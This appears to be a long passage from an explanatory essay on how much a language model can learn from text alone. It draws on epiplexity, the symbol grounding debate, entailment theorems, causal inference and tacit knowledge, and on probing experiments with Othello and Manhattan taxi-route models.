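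This is the prediction argument in its purest form, but no computer, however large, could run the learner exactly, because no algorithm can work out in general which programs will ever finish and give an answer.

It also gives a misleading picture of what real learners can do. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. If the generator turns a 256-bit seed into a gigabyte of output, a learner with unlimited computing power could reduce that output to the seed and a short program, but any learner that people could run would be unable to tell it from eight billion random bits.

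Finzi and colleagues give another case, DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. In the classical theories, a fixed computation can't produce more information than its input and program contain. The rules and the training method are simple to describe, so by that measure the large network that resulted contains almost no information. An observer with unlimited computing power could agree, since it could rerun all of the training itself, but for any other observer the network contains a great deal of information.

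### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a learner with a limited amount of computing time. Let X be a dataset drawn at random from some source, and let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can both generate such data and calculate their probability within time T. The best program is the one that gives the shortest total description:

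P* = argmin over P in 𝒫_T of { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }.

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over datasets from the source. If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. The two parts of the minimum then have separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures the structure that the learner can extract. H is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable to the learner. An endless repetition of 0101 has little of either. Coin flips and the output of a pseudorandom generator have high H and almost no S. A learner can therefore extract as little structure from a video of random static as from one of a blank wall, although the static is much harder to predict.

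No one can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate S by training neural networks. Their simpler method measures the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 2 over the first billion tokens and then stays there. The area is a triangle of 3 billion bits, so the network has absorbed roughly 375 megabytes of structure, and the remaining 2 bits per token count as entropy. A slower, more rigorous method trains a second network on text or images generated by the first and adds up the difference between the two networks' predictions during training. The simpler method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

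### A predictor more complex than its source

Next-token prediction trains a model to match the distribution of its data, as Beren (2026) stresses in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*. Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited learner can acquire more structure than there was in the process that produced the data, although training to match the data seems to rule this out. They tested the claim with cellular automata.

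An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers generated random rows of 32 cells, applied Rule 30 four times to each, and trained a small language model to predict the resulting row from the starting one. Then they hid the first h cells of the starting row, with h between 0 and 5.

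Increasing h makes the predictor's task much harder but hardly changes the program that generates these data, which still runs the rule forwards and then deletes a few cells. With five cells hidden, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible starting rows, and the model receives the result one cell at a time. To predict each cell well, it has to infer from the earlier cells which starting rows are still possible.

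The models' loss fell to h bits per row, the lowest possible value, and the computing power needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. The researchers inferred from this growth that the model ran every candidate forwards and discarded those that didn't match, but they didn't find that strategy inside the network. The estimated epiplexity also rose as they hid more cells. Similarly, the author of the detective novel can pick the murderer first and then plant the clues, but the reader has to work backwards from the clues to the murderer.

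In an easier version, the researchers gave the model a sequence of 512 symbols of eight kinds, in which the probability of each symbol depended on the one before. They also gave it some of these probabilities and hid the rest. The model learned to use the probabilities it was given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program that generated the sequence never estimates anything. Epiplexity was higher when the researchers hid some of the probabilities than when they hid all or none, because the model had to learn both to use known probabilities and to estimate missing ones.

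A shortage of computing power can also force a learner to acquire concepts. Another rule, number 54, produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. The researchers had models predict the row 64 steps ahead. With modest computing power, the best models predicted the final row directly, probably by learning what the moving patterns do, and their epiplexity grew as computing power increased. Above a certain level of computing power, a model that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped, since applying the rule repeatedly takes only a short program. By analogy, a learner with unlimited computing power could predict a bicycle crash by simulating every atom, with no concept of a bicycle, but a learner without enough computing power to do this would benefit from acquiring that concept.

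These experiments show that a predictor can need a longer program than the generator, without breaking any law of information theory. Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the difference can grow without limit. They do prove that for some sources of n bits, epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n. That is very slow growth (the base-2 logarithm of 10¹³ is about 43), and they acknowledge that structure in natural data seems to grow much faster.

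### Text compared with images

Finzi and colleagues also measured how much structure a limited learner can find in web text, records of chess games, and CIFAR-5M, a collection of small pictures. The main text and appendix say they used 5 billion tokens of each, but the caption of the results figure says 1 billion. Text had the most structure, followed by chess and then the pictures. Over 99% of the information in the pictures was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

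This was a narrow test. The largest networks had 160 million parameters. They processed text one character at a time and pictures row by row, as 32-by-32-pixel greyscale thumbnails. Large colour photographs with captions might give quite different results.

For larger datasets, the researchers relied on published measurements of how the loss falls as training data increase. If the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data D falls as (D₀/D)^β, then with ample computing power the simpler method gives

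S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

The constants D₀ and β come from earlier experiments on each kind of data. Putting them into the formula for a trillion tokens, and converting the results to bytes, gives these estimates:

| Data | β | D₀, in tokens | Structure in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1.49 × 10⁹ | About 11 gigabytes |
| Images as learned codes (32 × 32) | 0.560 | 1.63 × 10⁸ | About 1.7 gigabytes |
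| Video as learned codes | 0.718 | 1.79 × 10⁸ | About 0.9 gigabytes |
| Images as raw pixels (32 × 32) | 0.399 | 1.95 × 10⁶ | About 0.6 gigabytes |

The simpler method tends to overestimate, so the ranking matters more than the sizes. Text ranks ahead largely because its loss keeps falling slowly as the data grow, which suggests there is still more to learn. Gwern observes in another essay that adding other kinds of data to text has not much changed how fast models improve with scale.

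However, the comparison counts tokens, and a token of text is a piece of a word, while a token of an image may be a single pixel. The comparison also depends on what the model has to predict. Replacing the pixels with learned codes, which drop much of the fine detail, nearly triples the estimate for images of the same size. LeCun would expect roughly this, since he thinks models should predict a summary of a scene instead of its pixels. The low score for images may therefore reflect the method of learning more than what photographs contain.

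A high score doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task, as Finzi and colleagues emphasize, though they found some evidence of a connection in chess. One model read the moves of each game and then the final position. Another read the same games with the final position first, so it had to work out how the players could have reached it. The second order was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training, both models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the one that had seen the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. That task is close to the content of the games, however, and text could contain more structure than video but still lack the structure needed for riding a bicycle.

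### The falling apple

In the story "That Alien Message", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes an extreme claim about how much a learner could infer from very little data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

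titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, takes this to mean that the frames would give real support to Newton's theory and some to Einstein's. He grants that a few frames could reveal solid objects, three dimensions and perhaps constant acceleration. But nothing in them shows that masses attract each other. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple.

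A second apple would not help, because a webcam could not detect the attraction between the two. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them by about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but correcting it does not change the conclusion.) titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. The camera also could not show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity changes by less than one part in a million over a fall of one metre. Evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight passing near the Sun.

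Some readers replied that titotal should have imagined something like Solomonoff's learner instead of a clever physicist. They argued that the equations of physics might fit in a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes, which leaves plenty of data for picking out the right theory. Others pointed out that the learner must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple. That description could be much longer than the laws, and the learner might choose a theory with more complicated laws if it made the rest simpler. Readers didn't agree on how long the description would be. One guessed that a gigabyte of video might be enough.

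But a count of megabytes doesn't settle the dispute, since most of them record such things as the texture of the apple's skin. What matters is whether the two theories predict different frames. For the ideal learner, the odds of Einstein's theory (E) against Newton's (N) after seeing data D are

P(E | D) / P(N | D) = 2^−(K_E − K_N) × P(D | E) / P(D | N),

where K_E and K_N are the lengths of the two theories in bits. If both predict the same pixels, the last fraction is 1 and the frames don't change the odds at all. In its weak form, Yudkowsky's claim is true but trivial, because Solomonoff's learner is already considering general relativity, along with every other computable theory, before the first frame. titotal is right about the strong form.

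A learner trained on the web has much better evidence than one watching an apple. The web contains the measurements of Mercury's orbit, the eclipse photographs and Einstein's own papers, because people built instruments and published what they found.

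## The theoretical case that text leaves essential things out

Critics of the prediction argument doubt that any quantity of text can replace experience of the world. Einstein's first readers, for example, had used clocks, ridden on trains and watched things fall before they opened his papers, while a language model trained on the same papers has only the words. The critics make four main arguments: that symbols need a connection to the things they stand for, that some meanings are provably impossible to recover from strings, that watching differs from intervening, and that people cannot put many of their skills into words.

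### Words and things

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the problem of connecting symbols to things. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word is defined only by other words, so the learner never reaches anything but more symbols. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to something outside the system of symbols, and he called this connection grounding.

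In Stevan Harnad's proposal, only some words need a direct connection to perception. A learner grounds basic words such as "horse" and "stripes" by learning to sort the things it sees. It can then learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognize the first zebra it sees.

Bender and Koller make a similar point with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes so good at predicting the replies that it cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages the small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with some sticks, it has no useful answer because it knows nothing of bears or sticks. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, describe a harder test in which the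 octopus has to pick out a coconut from a set of objects. Its skill with "coconut" and other words would not help, because it has never encountered what any of them refer to.

The bear example is weaker than the coconut example. The octopus fails with the bear partly because it has overheard only two people. The web has many pages of advice about bears, and a model trained on them could tell the islander what to do with her sticks. More text of the same kind would give the octopus a fuller description of a coconut, but it still would not have seen one.

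Piantadosi and Hill argue that most of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, the way its concept relates to other concepts, rather than the thing it refers to. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, and people would still recognize it as a stamp because someone pays for it so that a letter will be delivered. People's concepts shape the sentences they write, so text contains evidence of how those concepts relate.

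Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks some of the conceptual role of "coconut", including what a coconut looks like. They count reference as one part of meaning that matters for some words and not for others. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that a theory based on conceptual roles still needs some contact with the world, because someone has to connect "this is a cat" with the experience of seeing a cat. Relations between concepts don't provide that connection on their own, just as a map can show every distance without showing which way is north.

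Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend text on other grounds. They compare two events at a picnic. Some ants leave a trail in the sand that by chance looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article. It was Gödel who proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. The name in Luke's message refers to Peano because of the word's history, which runs from Peano through generations of speakers to the article Luke read. Luke's beliefs can't explain the connection, because his only substantive belief about Peano is wrong.

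Philosophers call this view externalism. It also explains how someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can use both words correctly, by relying on experts in their community. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training data have the same kind of history, so a model's lack of contact with apples or Peano does not by itself prevent its words from referring to them. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the required way, and whether it must intend to use words as the community does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies on the second point that a speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that reference is possible without intentions.

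If externalism is right, a model's output is not meaningless in the way the ants' trail is. But this has much less bearing on general intelligence, because on this view reference requires so little knowledge. Luke's word refers to Peano even though he knows nothing important that is true of Peano. Similarly, a model's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model couldn't find one.

At least for a learner with a camera, captioned photographs are more useful for finding coconuts than either theory of meaning. Harnad's zebra example suggests that not every word would need a picture. But photographs do not connect "heavy" or "sticky" to how things feel.

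### What no learner can recover from strings

Thought experiments about octopuses depend on intuitions about what a very clever octopus could do. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) replaced the octopus with an algorithm and human language with a programming language so that they could prove results. Bender and Koller had also used the example of a system that reads code without ever seeing it run. One objection to this example was that programmers often write tests into their code. If one line sets x to 3 and the next asserts that x equals 3, the second line is a clue to what the first does.

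Merrill and colleagues let their learner check, as many times as it needs, whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. It passes if it can work out a representation of each expression that shows, for every context where two expressions can occur, whether they are equal.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can always pass. To represent "2+6", it goes through possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each has the same value as "2+6", and uses the first that does. It does the same for "5+3" and arrives at the same string, so it can tell that the two are equal without knowing what a number is.

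The learner can fail if values depend on context. One example is a family of programs that each check whether some number n is smaller than a secret number m. The secret number is the same in all of them, and it may be infinite. The learner has to determine when "n is smaller than m" has the same value as "true". If it tests many values of n up to 1,000, and the two match every time, m could be infinite. But m could also be 1,001, in which case the statement is false from n = 1,001 onwards. The learner has to stop after some number of tests, and some finite m will always fit the results as well as an infinite one does.

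The proof is valid, but it counts any learner that is wrong about even one number as failing, and the numbers have no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that the problem becomes easy if there is a largest n. The learner can then find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Someone who ran the programs on a computer but could not look up m would face the same difficulty as someone learning from text, because they too would have seen only finitely many results. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that a body or a camera would help. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar limit there.

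A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a result more favourable to text in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the first can't be true unless the second is also true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Many philosophers and linguists treat knowing what a sentence entails as a large part of understanding it.

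Their simplest case is a speaker who picks sentences at random from those they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that the speaker says sentence x and then sentence y. If x entails y, then y is true whenever x is, so after saying x the speaker is exactly as likely to say y as to repeat x:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx).

If x doesn't entail y, then y is false in some of the situations where the speaker says x, and y comes after x less often. A learner that knew how likely each sentence is to come after another could therefore tell which sentences entail which, without access to the situations.

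Real people choose what to say with more care. The second and more realistic speaker follows principles that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for conversation, and prefers sentences that give the listener new information at little cost in words. Such a speaker rarely says anything that the previous sentence already entails. Writing $ for the end of the text, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that for this speaker

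x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

Both sides compare the probability of saying y with the probability of stopping. The sides are equal when saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

The theorem assumes a language model that has learned all the probabilities perfectly. Estimating these probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, just to test entailment between four-word sentences. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, so it doesn't have to count. But the test also uses the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row, which happens so rarely that training barely penalizes a model for estimating it badly.

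*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. The test detected entailment well above chance, but usually in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, with entailed sentences more likely to come next rather than less.

The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. The researchers found that 0.24% of sentences in the Wikipedia sample and 1.88% in a collection of news articles were already entailed by the five sentences before them. They estimate that a speaker who avoided redundancy would produce such sentences at most about 0.001% of the time. Writers produce them when they sum up, explain and draw conclusions. The reversed test generally worked better on models that were better at predicting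 text, as one would expect if those models had learned more about how meaning affects what people write.

So the text does contain information about entailment, but its form depends on writers' habits, which the theorists had guessed wrong. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove a more general theorem that assumes no particular kind of speaker. If every difference in meaning changes the probability of at least one text, a perfect language model contains enough information to recover the meanings. The proof gives no method for recovering them, and there may be none that a computer could carry out.

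### Recovering what a speaker meant

Entailment belongs to sentences, whereas Bender and Koller define meaning as what a speaker intends. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, calculate how well a listener can recover that intention from the words alone. Let M be the meaning that the speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which includes the place, the people and the earlier conversation. The listener's uncertainty splits into two parts:

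H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, that remains after a listener hears the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the listener also knew the context. The second is the amount the context removes. In Mandarin, for example, a speaker can leave out a pronoun and say the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" Suppose people who say this mean "you" half the time, "we" a quarter of the time and "they" a quarter of the time. The words alone leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty. If anyone in the room would know who was meant, the first term on the right is zero, and the context supplies all 1.5 bits.

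A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(k − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The limit applies to every learner, including one with infinite training data, because the uncertainty comes from how people use the language.

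Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 904,996 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles, about 20% of which had a dropped pronoun. They gave language models each utterance by itself and trained a probe to read the intended pronoun from the models' activations. They calculated a maximum score of about 0.94. A simple baseline that copies the pronoun if there is one, and otherwise guesses "I", scored 0.85. The models did not do much better than this baseline, even those trained on images as well as text.

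These scores look high because four-fifths of the pronouns appear in the sentence. If a system gets all of those right, the ceiling of 0.94 corresponds to recovering about 70% of the dropped pronouns, and the baseline to about 26%. The models scored well below the ceiling and close to the baseline. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 forms of utterance, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for a dropped pronoun, and the baseline is the best score possible from knowing only which form was used. The models also had the rest of the sentence, but it seems to have helped them very little. None of them had more than 14 billion parameters, and a larger model might use the other words better.

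The second test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured squares and a listener tries to click on it. In 38,975 successful rounds, the listener could see all three squares and so could tell which one a phrase such as "darkish red" meant. Without the squares, the phrase covers a range of colours. The ceiling on accuracy for guessing the colour to within 0.2 on the researchers' distance scale was 0.70, and again no model exceeded it.

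A ceiling on single utterances says little about what a model can learn from long documents. The context C includes the earlier conversation, which a language model normally has in front of it when it predicts the next word. If T is the written part of the context and S is everything else, then

I(M; C | U) = I(M; T | U) + I(M; S | U, T).

A reader of the whole script can recover the first term. For example, an earlier line may mention that two friends have just had dinner together, and a later one may be "no, I ran out". Only the second term can't be recovered from text. It should be much smaller for a novel or an encyclopedia article than for a line of dialogue, since the author knows that readers can't see the room. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to later work.

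Knowing what one speaker meant is also different from knowing how the world is. If each sentence about a yes-or-no question gives the right answer only 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority among 1,000 such sentences will be wrong less than once in a billion. A model can therefore be unsure who was offered chewing gum in most of the scenes it reads and still learn a great deal about chewing gum and dinners. The ceiling matters for an assistant that gets a short request from someone whose situation it can't see, but a person who received the same request by letter would face it too.

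### Watching and intervening

A reader who understands every sentence may still not know what would happen if someone acted differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, from lowest to highest: which things tend to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted otherwise.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022) that answers at a lower level almost never settle the questions above it, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost any system of causes, therefore, another system would produce exactly the same observations, in the same proportions, but respond differently to an intervention. "Almost any" here means that a system chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception.

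Suppose someone observes 1,000 cyclists for a year. Of the 500 who wear gloves, 50 fall. Of the 500 who don't, 150 fall. Two explanations fit these records perfectly. One is that gloves improve grip and so prevent falls. The other is that gloves do nothing, but experienced riders wear them and beginners don't.

| | If gloves prevent falls | If only experience does |
|---|---|---|
| Falls among 500 riders with gloves | 50 | 50 |
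| Falls among 500 riders without gloves | 150 | 150 |
| Falls if all 1,000 riders had to wear gloves | 100 | 200 |

Observing a million cyclists instead of a thousand would make the first two rows more precise but would not change the third. In Pearl's notation, the records give P(fall | gloves), which is 10%, but a cyclist deciding whether to buy gloves needs to know P(fall | do(gloves)), which is 10% under one explanation and 20% under the other.

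In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to argue against language models, which learn from text they can't affect. They prefer world models in the strong sense, which predict the results of actions. But they concede that such a system may also mistake correlation for causation if it learns only by watching. The theorem therefore doesn't support replacing text with video, since hours of film of cyclists with and without gloves would fit the same two explanations.

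The best reply is that people intervene all the time and write down what happens. If a web page reports that researchers handed out gloves by lottery to 500 riders and that 100 of them fell, a model can learn the result of an intervention just by reading the page. Here, the 20% fall rate favours experience over gloves as the explanation. The web has a huge number of these reports, including clinical trials, recipes that went wrong, and forum posts by programmers who changed one line and saw the error go away. The theorem still applies where nobody has tried the intervention or published the result, but a person learning only from a library would face the same limit.

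A written description can also specify exactly what every action will do. Alaswad and colleagues invented a game, wrote its rules in ordinary English, and turned the rules into a simulator. Agents that practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning then won about 79% of their games, against 11% for language models that worked from text. The text evidently contained enough information to play well, since the simulator was built from it alone. The comparison covers only one game, and it can't separate the effects of the agents' two advantages, which were training in that game and an exact record of its state.

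Passive data can also teach a learner how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert that first intervened on a system to find out which variables affected the goal, and then used what it had found. The agents only observed during training, but once they could act, they experimented on new systems and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could also generalize such strategies from a few examples in their input, particularly when the examples came with explanations.

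This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents discovered the new links by intervening. But it weakens the inference that a model trained passively will be ignorant of causes. A model could learn from textbooks how to assign gloves by lottery, then use the lottery to learn what effect gloves have. It would still need someone to let it hand out the gloves, so the scraped data would not be enough on its own.

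### Skills that people can't describe

Written accounts of what people do can include only what people are able to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this kind of knowledge tacit. One of his examples, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), was riding a bicycle. He worked out that, for a given angle of imbalance, a cyclist must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and Polanyi doubted that learning it would help anyone to ride.

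The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the point into a criticism of AI. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules but experts respond directly to the situation, having seen thousands like it. They had the chess master Julio Kaplan play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. The arithmetic should have left him little room for conscious reasoning about the game, but he still more than held his own. They also cite a study of air force instructors who taught trainees a fixed order for scanning the instruments. Measurements of their eye movements showed that the instructors didn't follow this order themselves, so a model trained on the flying manual would have learned a beginner's rule that the experts didn't use.

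Dreyfus was criticizing the AI of his time, in which programmers wrote down experts' rules for a computer to follow. Language models learn from examples, which is much closer to how he thought people become experts. People can also leave a record of a skill without describing it, so tacit knowledge is missing from the scrape only if its results are missing too. Few English speakers can explain why "a big red ball" sounds better than "a red big ball", but nearly everything they write follows the pattern, and a model can learn it from their sentences. Kaplan may not have known how he chose his chess moves, but a written list of them would still have been a record of his judgement.

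This reply also applies to some of what people see, because photographs record it. Polanyi's leading example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) was that we can recognize a face among a thousand without being able to say how. Computers now do this well after training on labelled photographs, although nobody has written down the rule. The same approach should work for other judgements that experts make by eye, such as a radiologist's diagnosis from an X-ray, even if they can't explain them, as long as the pictures are available with the verdicts.

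Practical laboratory skills can be hard to learn from text. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none had succeeded using written sources alone, and that those who succeeded had spent time with people who already had a working laser. Papers left out some details because of ordinary secrecy, but they left out others because the builders didn't realize they knew them. For example, scientists copied the length of certain electrical leads correctly before they understood why it mattered. Once they understood, they could write it down, so tacit knowledge can become written knowledge. A model trained on the whole web also has much more to go on than a reader of a few papers.

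A photograph of a working laser might have shown the length of the leads, but photographs are less useful for skills that consist of movement. A picture of a cyclist leaning at 14 degrees could show a steady turn or the middle of a fall. Video removes much of this ambiguity, and how much of a skill robots can learn from it is an experimental question. But cameras can't record forces that cancel out. If a cyclist grips the handlebars twice as hard with both hands, the bicycle follows the same path and looks the same on film, though the rider may handle the next pothole differently.

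## Experiments on models trained on data with known rules

Theory does not settle how much a real network learns from its data. This is hard to measure with web pages, because nobody has a complete record of the world they describe. Researchers have therefore trained models on data from small worlds with fixed rules, such as board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits, where they know the true state at every step and can check whether a model represents it.

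These experiments mainly test whether a model can extract information that its training data contain. In Othello, for example, the moves played so far determine the board for anyone who knows the rules, and with enough games a learner can work out the rules too. If a model trained on the moves doesn't represent the board, missing information can't be the reason. The experiments don't test what happens when the data leave something out altogether, such as how hard a cyclist grips the handlebars.

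### Reading and editing an internal board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs all over the board, which a list of moves doesn't include.

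In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4 or H6. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, and nothing in its 60 tokens indicated that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all games.

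To find out whether the model tracked the board, the researchers used probes. Each layer of the model represents the game so far as 512 numbers. For every square, a probe converts those numbers into probabilities that the square is empty, black or white. The researchers trained each probe on positions whose boards they had calculated, then tested it on other positions. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong when it read the model layer that gave the fewest errors.

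The more complicated probe might have computed the board itself. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. It got about 26% of the squares wrong, so the accuracy depended on what the model had learned. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, later found that even a linear probe can read the board from the same model if it reports each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires that a simple probe can read it from the network and that no equally simple function can read the same thing from the raw input. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2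 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

To test whether the model also uses this internal board, the Othello researchers edited it. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6 and they want the model to proceed as if the disc were black. They adjust the activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss when the target is the edited board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeat this until the probe reports a black disc on E6, and make the same edit in the later layers, which would otherwise undo it by drawing on unedited information. Then they let the model finish its calculation and compare its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

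If the edits had not changed the model's predictions, it would have made an average of 2.68 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. After the edits it made 0.12. For edited boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model therefore uses its internal board to choose moves, and it applies the rules correctly even to boards that could not have appeared in its training data.

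Probes have also found hidden states in a model trained on computer programs. In *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard used programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text gave examples of the grid before and after the program ran, followed by the program, but not the states in between. As the trained model wrote a program, a linear probe could read simplified facts about the robot's current and future states from the model's activations. To check that the probe hadn't just learned to interpret the programs, Jin and Rinard gave the commands different meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting states. These probes did worse, which suggests that the activations contained the original meanings.

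The Othello model needed a great deal of data to learn a game whose rules fit on a page. Its 20 million training games contained about 1.2 billion moves. When the researchers trained it on about 112,000 championship games instead, its top prediction was an illegal move 5.2% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of the squares wrong.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) tested whether a model could recover the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text described a taxi trip by its origin, its destination and the moves between them, such as north, north-east or east. There were three sets of texts. In the first, the taxi took the shortest route. In the second, it took the route that would have been shortest if the streets had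 slightly different lengths. In the third, it moved at random.

All the models did well on the usual tests. Almost every next move they predicted was legal, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

But predicting a legal next move can be much easier than tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game will choose a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

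They therefore added a stricter test. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other, so a model with the right map should treat the two routes alike. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen move with a random legal one.

| Model trained on | Score for treating equivalent routes alike (perfect = 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detour at 10% of moves | Valid routes, detour at 75% of moves |
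|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that would make each model's routes possible. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Random errors couldn't account for this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true map.

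Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map in the random-walk model's activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. A probe could also predict which intersection each legal move would lead to, and it was right 89% of the time at intersections outside its own training set.

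They then edited the taxi's position in the model's activations. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the activations typical of its actual intersection and added those typical of another, from which a different move would reach the destination. In 200 test cases, the model made the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It made that move 8% of the time when they added the activations typical of a random intersection instead, and never when they made no edit.

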